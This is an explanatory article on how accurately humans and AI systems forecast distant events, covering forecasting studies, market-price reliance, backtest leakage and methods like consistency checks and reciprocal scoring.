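Public forecasting sites have far more data, but simply comparing accuracy by horizon can be very misleading. In 2021, Dillon analyzed 47,548 forecasts from the hobbyist site PredictionBook for the research organization Rethink Priorities. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead, 0.149 at three to five years and 0.140 beyond five years, so people seemed to be more accurate at longer horizons.

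The likely explanation is that people ask different kinds of questions about the distant future. A near question might ask whether a share price will rise this month, which is close to a coin toss. A distant one might ask whether some dramatic event will happen by 2035, and "probably not" is a good answer to many of those. Here is an invented example in which forecasters do worse at long range on both kinds of question, yet score better overall:

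| | Score on hard questions | Score on easy questions | Share that are hard | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.20 | 0.04 | 70% | 0.152 |
| Distant | 0.24 | 0.05 | 30% | 0.107 |

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Dillon considers it a very plausible explanation and cites separate evidence that earlier forecasts on a given PredictionBook question are less accurate than later ones.

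PredictionBook's users also consistently overestimated the chance that things would happen at long range. When Dillon fitted a correction to forecasts more than five years ahead, it turned a forecast of 60% into about 41%. The correction is rough, but the bias is probably real, because unresolved questions should distort the record the other way. A question about whether something will happen by 2035 can resolve early only if the answer is Yes, so a young site's resolved long-range questions should include too many events that happened.

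In a raw comparison, Metaculus's Community Prediction was less accurate over longer horizons, as expected. It scored 0.151 on horizons under a year, and 0.167 and 0.169 on two groups of longer ones (lower scores are better). But there were only 798 questions, and few had distant resolution dates. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* found only eight that could be scored five years before they resolved.

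### Why older forecasts are hard to judge

Muehlhauser looked for older collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little to learn from them. Many were too vague to score. For example, forecasters in 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable.

Most gave no probabilities either, so nobody can check their calibration. Their successes are also hard to judge without a simple rule to compare them with, since anyone can be right by predicting the obvious. Few organizers planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

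People can disagree about whether even a precise forecast was correct. In 1978, someone forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%. A study commissioned by Open Philanthropy treated the forecast as a prediction of when the share would first reach 55.2%. Under that reading, the forecast was counted as wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser thought it more reasonable to call the forecast nearly correct.

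Tetlock's nuclear and border forecasts avoid most of these problems, because they have probabilities, fairly clear criteria and a base rate for comparison. In 2015, Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters could predict "anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious". The nuclear results are some evidence that forecasters can do this, though only on one narrow subject.

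### Forecasts of AI progress

AI is a harder test because it has changed quickly. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject specialists about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Many of these were about events two or three years away, so they count as long-range here, though the institute calls them short-term.

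The forecasters badly underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad exam | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
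| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters did worse on all four questions, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38. General forecasting skill did not make up for knowing less about the subject, much as in Tetlock's nuclear forecasts.

The forecasters expected too much progress on climate technology, so they weren't too cautious about every technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

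Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of the group's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. A program that only extended trends would therefore have at least matched the typical superforecaster on these questions. Anyone claiming that people lead AI at long range should specify whether they mean individuals or teams, and whether those forecasters also beat the trend rule.

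Top forecasters still underestimated the speed of AI progress in 2026, according to Alexander. That summer, Alexander writes, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem by the end of the year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The forecast looked only about half a year ahead, so a long horizon can't explain the mistake.

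In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 38% chance of "yes" on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a question from 2020. That doesn't contradict the 5% forecast, because the question is about who will solve the next problem, whenever that happens.

Even people who expected rapid AI progress have had to revise their forecasts. Earlier in 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 5.5 months. They shortened their estimates to 4 and 4.5 months after AI coding agents improved faster than they expected. The effect of an error like this grows the further ahead the forecast looks. Doubling every 5.5 months multiplies the length by about 4.5 in one year and 93 in three, while doubling every 4 months multiplies it by 8 in one year and 512 in three.

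### Many mistakes or one?

Some of the experts Alexander mentions don't think these failures show a problem with AI forecasting. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in twenty of the events they give a 5% chance should happen. Also, 5% was not an obviously careless estimate for the Millennium Problems, since people had solved only one of the seven in the first 25 years of the prizes, or about a 4% chance per year of any being solved.

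The four misses from 2022 are also weaker evidence against the superforecasters if they share a cause. Faster general progress in language models would make all four outcomes more likely at once. The superforecasters' probabilities imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening if the outcomes were independent, but the chance could be as high as 2.3% (1 in 43) if they always happened together or not at all. Dillon makes the same point about long-range forecasts in general, noting that the pandemic probably upset many predictions made in 2015 on quite different subjects.

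A shared cause explains the 2022 misses better than it explains the later ones, because by 2026 forecasters had seen several years of surprisingly fast progress and could have adjusted. Alexander says top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. That would be strong evidence of a lasting bias if the forecasts were a fair sample rather than a selection of memorable failures.

More of the institute's 2022 questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

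## Why might AI forecasters do worse on distant questions?

No study has yet shown that AI forecasters fall behind human forecasters as questions get more distant. People who expect this have given several reasons, only some of which are specific to distant questions. The others apply just as much to a question about next week.

### Everyone's errors grow with distance

An error in a base rate grows with the horizon, as noted earlier, but not forever. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each month, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 3%:

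| Horizon | True chance | Forecast | Error in points | Average addition to Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 | 0.0001 |
| 1 year | 21.5% | 30.6% | 9.1 | 0.008 |
| 40 months | 55.4% | 70.4% | 15.0 | 0.022 |
| 5 years | 70.2% | 83.9% | 13.7 | 0.019 |
| 20 years | 99.2% | 99.9% | 0.7 | under 0.0001 |

The mistake affects the forecast most after a little over three years. Its effect then shrinks, because after twenty years the event has almost certainly happened under either estimate.

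The same arithmetic applies to people, so it can't explain why AI in particular would fall behind, and it could even help AI. If a bot puts the monthly chance at 2.5% and a person puts it at 3%, the bot's lead in Brier score is under 0.0001 at one month, about 0.006 at one year and about 0.013 at five years. To explain the reported split, a weakness has to worsen AI's forecasts more than people's.

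AI's errors grow as it forecasts further ahead when the type of question stays the same. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. Each model read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast its state at later turns. The average Brier score of nine models worsened from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.287 at turn 210, then improved slightly to 0.264 at turn 270. On numerical questions, such as how many cities a civilization would have, the error at turn 270 was 4.8 times the error at turn 90.

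We don't know whether people's errors would have grown more slowly. Lee and colleagues had a group of ten people answer 24 of the numerical questions, and the group's average forecast did about as well as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

### Less of the answer exists to look up

Search helps bots a lot on questions that resolve soon, but it should help less on a question about 2030 because fewer relevant documents exist. AI's advantage should therefore shrink on more distant questions, though this is no reason to expect people to take the lead, since they can't look up the answer either.

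Reading more news could hurt AI forecasts on distant questions if bots give recent events too much weight. Karkar and Chopra (2025) found in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* that adding news articles improved models' forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others. The models sometimes relied on rumors, overreacted to the latest events or drifted from the question's definitions. A minister's threat to resign is useful evidence about next week, but a bot that lets it influence a forecast for 2030 may do worse than one that never read about it. Running the same bot with and without search on questions with several time horizons would show whether this happens.

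*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) points the other way. It compared models with prediction-market prices at different times before each question resolved. Some of the best models were more accurate than the market when the outcome was still far off, and less accurate near the end, when traders reacted to news faster than the models did. The paper suggests that broad knowledge helps models most when there is little news to go on. But its shortest category covers the last three hours before resolution, so "far off" may mean days or weeks. It also compared the models with a market, not a team of superforecasters.

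### There are fewer market prices to lean on

Prediction-market prices are unusually useful to look up because they already combine many people's judgments. If bots rely on prices more than people do, they should do worse on questions without one.

Some models have relied almost completely on market prices. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. It was the best model on those questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones.

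Seeing the price helps a basic model a lot. ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. According to Dominus, they typically scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely better than guessing. With it they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. The comparison shows how much a price can help, but these models had no search tools, so it doesn't show how badly a modern bot would do without the price.

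Bots also tend to follow prices when they do their own research. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Guo (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches. None had a better Brier score than the betting market, and betting against the market lost money for all four. The models cited the market in anywhere from 12% to 100% of their forecasts, yet all four picked the same result in 92% of matches. A model can therefore agree with the market without mentioning it, perhaps because it has read the same team news.

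The main evidence that this reliance has a drawback is the *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024, which used controls to keep later information from an AI system. The system matched the market but didn't beat it. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and a week before the September 2025 meeting it had listed two such trackers as its starting points. The *Financial Times* concluded that the system did not yet have the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

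Good Judgment sees the result as a structural weakness, because an AI that starts from market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. It cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices shifted sharply toward an end to the Fed's rate increases, while the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that its superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than the futures in 2024 and 2025.

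That is reasonable evidence that the best people can beat this market and that one AI system couldn't. But the Fed schedules only eight rate meetings a year, so the AI test can have covered at most about 14. Good Judgment also sells the forecasts it is praising, and the bank collapse is a single case, chosen after the outcome was known. Some human forecasters copy prices too. Dominus quotes a superforecaster on ForecastBench who wrote that the current market price of 36% was "about right".

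The Fed test also gives little evidence about horizon, because its published examples are forecasts for the next meeting. If the price explanation is right, AI should struggle on any question without a market, even one about next week, and do reasonably well on a distant question with a good market. For example, an AI could copy the market price on ForecastBench's question about a human reaching Mars by 2030, and a person would have to beat that price to beat the AI.

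### Developers train and select systems on questions that settle quickly

Training a model and choosing between two versions of a bot both require known outcomes, which favors questions that resolve within weeks. Good Judgment points out that ForecastBench's results have the same bias.

Rules of thumb that work on short-range questions can fail on distant ones. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) found that questions about whether a large institution's announced plan will happen within three months almost always resolve No. If a plan has a steady 3% chance of going through each month, the chance is 9% within three months but 84% within five years. A bot that had learned only to expect delay would do well on the three-month question but badly on the five-year one.

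There is stronger evidence that models chosen for short-range accuracy can be the wrong ones for longer ranges. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared 28 models' numerical forecasts in Freeciv with their general ability, measured by a combined score on standard AI tests. More capable models forecast better at the shortest horizon (rank correlation +0.67) but worse at the longest (−0.42).

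The pattern also appeared in real data. The researchers gave models the first twelve weeks of measles case counts for each season in each US state from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine, and asked for forecasts up to twenty weeks ahead. The correlation between model ability and accuracy was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for those twenty weeks ahead. More capable models detected the exponential growth in cases and raised their high-end estimates accordingly, even though epidemics eventually peak and decline.

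To check the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, and a comparison set that grew linearly before dropping. More capable models did worse on the epidemics (−0.62) and better on the linear series (+0.61). A sudden drop therefore isn't enough to cause the problem unless it follows fast growth.

Yes-or-no questions hide this problem. Suppose weekly cases are at 1,000 and later fall to 800. Two models each give a 70% chance that cases will be above 1,000, so they get the same Brier score. But one gives a 10% chance that cases will exceed 3,000, and the other gives the same chance that they will exceed 50,000. The standard penalty for an upper estimate like this is one-tenth of its distance above the outcome, which is 220 for the first model and 4,920 for the second. In Freeciv, more capable models looked worse at long range on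 numerical scoring but better on yes-or-no scoring. ForecastBench has used only yes-or-no questions, although the Forecasting Research Institute has announced that it will add questions about ranges of values.

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to contribute. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after this stage. On the artificial epidemics, post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. This training was general, not specific to forecasting, so the results don't show what Mantic's methods would do.

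The experiments also differ from a bot's normal work. In most of them, the models received unlabeled numbers, had no search tools and reasoned as little as their settings allowed. When the researchers told the models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases in a named country, the result reversed and more capable models did better. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. More reasoning may not help, because the Freeciv result got stronger (−0.56) when the researchers counted only models that reason by default.

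If this explanation is right, the bots at the top of short-range rankings won't always be the best at long range. It is less useful for predicting whether people will beat them, because superforecasters also earned their title mostly on short-range questions, so this kind of selection affects both groups.

### Chains of conditions

Many distant events depend on several earlier ones. For a new treaty to be in force by 2031, governments may have to open talks, agree on a text, sign it and ratify it. A forecaster has to estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened.

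Small errors compound along the chain. If each step has a true chance of 80% and a forecaster says 85%, the forecast for two steps is 72% when the true chance is 64%. For six steps, it is 38% when the true chance is 26%, which is too high by almost half.

AI systems have had particular trouble with conditional questions like these. Alexander, writing in November 2026, says the Forecasting Research Institute tested this "about a year ago" and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand the concept. The finding therefore dates from around late 2025, before most of the bots in the summer 2026 Cup existed in their current form. The experts Alexander spoke to expected models to improve gradually rather than suddenly once they grasped the idea.

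Lee and colleagues have tried one way of measuring this skill. Their program copies a saved Freeciv game, changes one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and plays both versions forward, so a conditional question has an actual answer in each. In a small trial, conditional wording that changed nothing left the Brier score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost the same (0.165, compared with 0.169), so the word "if" alone did not make its forecasts less accurate. Lee and colleagues call these trials demonstrations and had no human scores to compare them with.

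Models' probabilities for related events also tend to be inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about related events in stock returns and calculated how much a bettor could win for certain by exploiting the inconsistencies. Suppose a model gives an event a 20% chance of happening this year, a 15% chance of happening for the first time next year and a 28% chance of happening within the two years. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 35%. At these odds, a bettor could sell bets that pay $1 on each separate year for 35 cents in total, buy the same bet on the two-year period for 28 cents, and keep 7 cents whatever happens.

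Andrews and Sarkar found that inconsistency increased when events had richer logical connections, and that irrelevant details could increase it tenfold. A model has more opportunities to make such errors when a long-range forecast depends on many connected steps. People make these errors too. Tetlock's forecasters, for example, underestimated how risk adds up over 25 years.

This may be one of the easier weaknesses for developers to fix. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a tool that forecasts an outcome with and without a condition in a single run, so that the two answers stay consistent, though they can still be wrong. A program can also work through far more branches than a person would. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 possible combinations. Alexander thinks that asking people to work through them all would be crazy, but that asking an AI would only increase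 its running costs.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* raises a related objection, that conditional questions measure correlation rather than what a choice would cause. A bad economy might help the Democrats win an election and then continue afterward, so the economy could look worse "if the Democrats win" even if they did it no harm. A policymaker needs to separate correlation from causation here, but someone who only wants to predict the economy doesn't.

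If chains are the main difficulty, AI should do worse than people on conditional questions, whether they are about next month or next decade, and it should do fine on distant questions that depend on a single slow trend.

### Judgment about novel events

The oldest objection to AI forecasters is that they lack the life experience that teaches people how things usually go. This would matter more on distant questions because there is more time for surprises. If there is a 10% chance each year of an upheaval that makes past data a poor guide, the chance of at least one is under 1% in a month and 41% in five years.

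Good Judgment's Warren Hatch told the *New York Times* in early 2026 that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". Hatch expects people to keep a role in those situations.

De Neufville still says that AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, but by August 2026 he had come to think that judgment is less important to forecasting than he once did, because AI is fast enough to analyze past cases instead. He also stopped doubting that language models could produce new insights, because they had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. He still sees flaws in AI forecasters, such as misapplied probability, overconfidence and missed connections, but human forecasters share them.

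Speed is a good substitute for judgment only when there are relevant past cases to analyze. When an event has no close precedent, someone still has to decide which cases count as similar, and searching more widely doesn't settle that. De Neufville and Hatch both have a commercial interest in their views.

In one of Merrill and colleagues' examples, a model had the right knowledge but used poor judgment. Forecasting prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of 1985–1989, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilize prices, then wrote "But following the trend..." and gave central estimates about seven million times too high. Experienced forecasters might well have given the reform a higher probability, but the researchers didn't ask any.

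People's judgment about unprecedented change isn't reliable either, and their forecasts of AI progress, like the bots', have been too low. The explanation would gain support if people beat bots on short-range questions about surprising events. The superforecasters' calm after the bank collapse may be an example, but they were compared with the futures market, not an AI.

### Is it distance or the kind of question?

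Several of these explanations could apply to questions at any range. A question can lack data, market prices or precedents whether it resolves next week or in ten years. Hatch's remark is about sparse data and changing conditions, which are more common in distant questions but also occur in short-range ones. On this view, AI forecasters do worse on distant questions because those questions more often have these problems, not because of the distance itself.

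AI systems did better on the more distant questions about the 2026 football World Cup. In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models to predict each of the 104 matches shortly before kickoff. The models could search the web and had a file on each team that the researchers updated daily. Before the first match, the models also answered questions about the whole tournament that would take up to 39 days to settle.

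On single matches, the models picked the right result (a win for either side or a draw) 63.9% of the time. Always picking the bookmaker's favorite would have been right 64.4% of the time. But the models also correctly named 62 of 72 group winners, or 86%, and 21 of 24 semi-finalists weeks ahead. Random guessing would be right for one group winner in four and one match result in three, so the group questions weren't easier by that measure.

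The likely reason is that luck evens out over several games. A team with a 60% chance of winning each game has a 71% chance of winning a best-of-seven series. A single match between equal teams is close to a coin toss, no matter how much a forecaster knows.

The models' accuracy depended on how evenly matched the teams were. In the round of 32, when many matches had a clear favorite, 86.5% of their picks were right. In the semi-finals, when their files on the teams were longest, one of their twelve picks was right. There were only two semi-finals, and the bookmaker's favorite lost both, so the drop is partly bad luck. Across the 16 matches from the round of 16 onward, the models were right on about 40% of their picks, and the favorites won half the matches.

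The study has no human forecasters and no bookmaker comparison for the group winners, so backing the favorite in each group might have done just as well. The models also gave single answers instead of probabilities, and 39 days is still short-range. But the World Cup results do show that a more distant question can be easier than a nearer one on the same subject.

The kind of question can also affect accuracy, even when the horizon is the same. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI development over the next five years. Most of its technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would reason in notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions did not. This is a single forecast, made by a person rather than an AI, but the horizon can't explain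 the gap because both sets of predictions covered the same years.

The kind of question can't be the whole explanation. In the measles test, the disease, states and format stayed the same, but the abler models went from forecasting better than the weaker ones to forecasting worse as the horizon grew. On the artificial series that grew in a straight line, the abler models still forecast better 210 steps ahead. Distance can therefore make forecasts worse by itself, but how much depends on the subject. A forecaster who does well on steady trends ten years out may still do badly on an epidemic five months out.

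## How can a long-range forecast be tested before its date arrives?

Nobody can score a five-year forecast made in December 2026 until December 2031, and by then the developer will almost certainly have replaced the system that produced it. The best single model on FutureSearch's test of past questions was Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, and by August, on the next edition of the test, it was Claude Opus 5. Researchers have found several ways to get results sooner, but none directly measures how accurately a current system forecasts distant real-world events.

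### Tests on past questions

In a backtest, researchers take a model whose training ended before some past date, ask it about events after that date, and compare its forecasts with what happened. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a backtest with 1,417 questions and a frozen collection of 15 million documents for the models to search. This backtest can detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004.

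Backtesting is precise enough to rank current models, but only on short-range questions, because a backtest's horizon can't be longer than the time since the model's training ended. The questions in FutureSearch's latest edition date from late April or May 2026, and the scores run to August, so the longest horizon is about four months. A five-year backtest today would need a model whose training ended by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released.

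### How the answers leak

Backtests can also give a model information from after the forecast date, which is called leakage. Search can cause leakage even when results are limited by date, because website owners often edit pages without changing the date. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result had a January date but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

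Frozen copies of web pages keep out later edits, but the order of search results can still reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, though it became widely known only after the pandemic began. The search tool in Liptay and colleagues' test runs a live search and then keeps only the pages with archived copies, so it may have the same problem.

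A second source is hindsight in choosing the questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a researcher running a backtest in 2025 could include the question only if she had already died, making the answer No. A model that has the test date can infer that answer without forecasting.

Testing only on questions that have already resolved can bias a backtest, and the problem is worst for long-range questions. Suppose 100 questions from 2021 each ask whether something will happen by 2036, and each has a 30% chance of Yes spread evenly over the fifteen years. By 2026, about 10 of the events will have happened and the other questions will still be open, so a backtest of the resolved questions would contain only Yes answers. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one published set of questions and 10% of another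 had this kind of flaw. They recommend using only questions that would have resolved by the time of the test, whatever the answer.

The third source is the model's own memory. Developers publish the date when a model's training data ends, but these dates are approximate. Asking the model for the date doesn't help much either. FutureSearch estimated the dates for three models by quizzing them about past events, and found that two of them had given answers that were months off. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 Metaculus questions and found that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work.

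Even a partial memory can improve a score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull from the honest forecast toward the outcome. Suppose a model would honestly have given 40% to an event that happened:

| Pull toward the outcome | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.36 | 0% |
| 30% | 58% | 0.18 | 51% |
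| 50% | 70% | 0.09 | 75% |
| Complete | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training ended. Zhang and Stadie show that a similar comparison can produce false positives. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after training ended, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, which would normally suggest leakage. Models know most about the period just before their training ended, and that knowledge gradually goes out of date.

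A second model can help separate leakage from the effect of ageing knowledge if it has seen none of the answers and its knowledge ages in the same way. If the suspect model's Brier score worsens by 0.06 between the earlier and later questions, and the second model's worsens by 0.03, leakage accounts for the remaining 0.03. Zhang and Stadie used methods of this kind and found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious on the simple check.

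Newer models also have the advantage of knowing more recent news, even without leakage. In FutureSearch's latest test, the models' training ended between June 2025 and May 2026, and the winner, Claude Opus 5, had the latest date. It couldn't name the winners of major events in May 2026, such as the Kentucky Derby, and FutureSearch found no sign that it knew any answers. But it knew more about the news that spring, which may have helped it search.

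Even a backtest with no leakage can give a high score to a system that made a lucky guess. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that treats one result of the 2024 US election as certain when forecasting events in 2025. If it guesses right, many of its forecasts will score well. Testing over several separate periods would expose such systems, but only five separate five-year periods have passed since 2000.

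### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can test much longer horizons by training a new model only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They used the model to calculate how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

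This does not yet test forecasting, because a description can be surprising just for using words that didn't exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how much less accurate such models' forecasts become as the horizon lengthens.

Keeping later text out of a model's training data is difficult. Scans of old books can include modern library stamps and notes such as "Digitized by Google", according to Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*. An earlier version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War. Yet it forecasts that a second world war is unlikely, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. A bad forecast therefore doesn't prove that a model's training text was free of later material.

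Turning such a model into a chatbot can introduce more modern knowledge. For example, Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers during training. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this risk by training their model on answers that used only words from the old source documents and a short list of common words such as "the".

These models are also weak. Luo and colleagues' model, which has 7.24 billion parameters, answered 43% of the questions on an easy science test correctly, while a modern model with 4 billion parameters answered 77% correctly. If a model like this forecasts badly fifty years ahead, that is little evidence of what a current system could do.

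Models with more recent cutoffs would be more useful for studying five-year forecasts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes ChronoGPT, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could already check the 2019 model's five-year forecasts. But the largest models in such yearly series have only 4 billion parameters, so they are far less capable than the models behind today's best bots.

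### Consistency checks

Forecasts that contradict each other can't all be right, whatever happens. Suppose a system gives an event a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2028 and a 25% chance by the end of 2030. If the event happens by the end of 2028, it has also happened by the end of 2030, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first.

As with the inconsistent stock-return forecasts described earlier, a bettor could profit from the mistake whatever happened, in this case by at least 5 cents on each $1 bet.

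Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten rules of this kind and measure each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee in a market with logarithmic scoring. For this rule, if a is the probability for 2028, b is the probability for 2030 and a is larger than b, their definition gives:

violation = −2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

For 30% and 25%, the violation is about 0.003. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed only at 0.01 or more, because a model's answers vary a little from run to run. The 2028 forecast would have to be above 34% for the pair to fail. A single small contradiction may be noise, but a system that makes many has a real problem. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this type of check 27% of the time on questions from forecasting sites, and it failed 58% of checks that the chances of an event happening and not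 happening add up to 100%.

Consistency checks give results immediately, however far off the event is. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 checks for questions about events up to 2028. They also tested whether consistency predicts accuracy, using questions that resolved within a few months. The rule that best predicted accuracy was that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, must equal the chance of both. Models that broke this rule less had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites. But for the rule that the chances of Yes and No must add up to 100%, the correlation was −0.36 on questions based on news articles, meaning the more consistent models were somewhat less accurate.

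Passing the checks doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. If the system changed its answers to 25% for 2028 and 30% for 2030, they would be consistent, but the real chances might be 60% and 80%. A system that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including this one. Paleka and colleagues also built a program that corrected a model's inconsistent forecasts. The corrected forecasts did better on the checks the program was designed for, but they weren't reliably more accurate.

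### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for how well they predict another group's forecasts instead of the outcome. If each group expects the other to aim for accuracy, its best strategy is to do the same. The organizers can pay everyone right away, even if the question is about 2100.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested reciprocal scoring on questions with known outcomes in *Reciprocal Scoring*. People scored this way were as accurate as people scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that 1,284 people took part, and that those under reciprocal scoring spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those scored on outcomes.

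*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* criticizes the test for asking participants to predict superforecasters' forecasts, which gave them a stronger reason to be accurate than predicting the forecasts of people like themselves would have. The test also needed outcomes that the researchers could check, so it can't show that the method works for questions decades away.

The larger problem is that reciprocal scoring penalizes anyone who is right when the other group is wrong. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did achieve it, so someone who said 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25, much better than the superforecasters' 0.95. Under reciprocal scoring, that person would have lost to anyone who guessed 2.3%.

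An AI system could therefore score well by imitating superforecasters but couldn't show that it was better than them. Models trained on similar text may also agree with one another without being right. When Astral Codex Ten asked a long-range question, two AI systems answered 7% and 8.8%, and a superforecaster answered 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong for the same reason.

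### Early milestones

Another approach is to score forecasts of earlier events that make the distant outcome more or less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a treaty will be in force by 2031 and a 30% chance that formal talks will open by the end of 2027. If talks open, the forecaster would put the chance of the treaty at 50%. For the numbers to be consistent, the chance without talks must be about 7%:

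0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 7% ≈ 20%

The opening of talks is a useful milestone because it would change the forecast a lot. If it raised the chance of a treaty only from 20% to 22%, it would be weak evidence.

The best example so far comes from the 2022 forecasts of AI progress. Four AI milestones had resolved by mid-2025, and the specialists had given all four higher probabilities than the superforecasters had. The specialists gave the combined result about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did if the milestones were independent, but only about four times as much if all four depended entirely on one cause. Either ratio is some reason to prefer the specialists' 9% to the superforecasters' 1% as the probability that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.

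But milestones test only the first part of a long-range forecast. In the treaty example, a second forecaster might also give talks a 30% chance but think talks would lead to a treaty only 10% of the time. Both forecasters would get the same score on the milestone, even though they disagree about the step that matters most.

Choosing the milestones also requires judgment. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring to help judge which early questions are most informative. They think the approach would be worthwhile even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead.

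### Replayable game worlds

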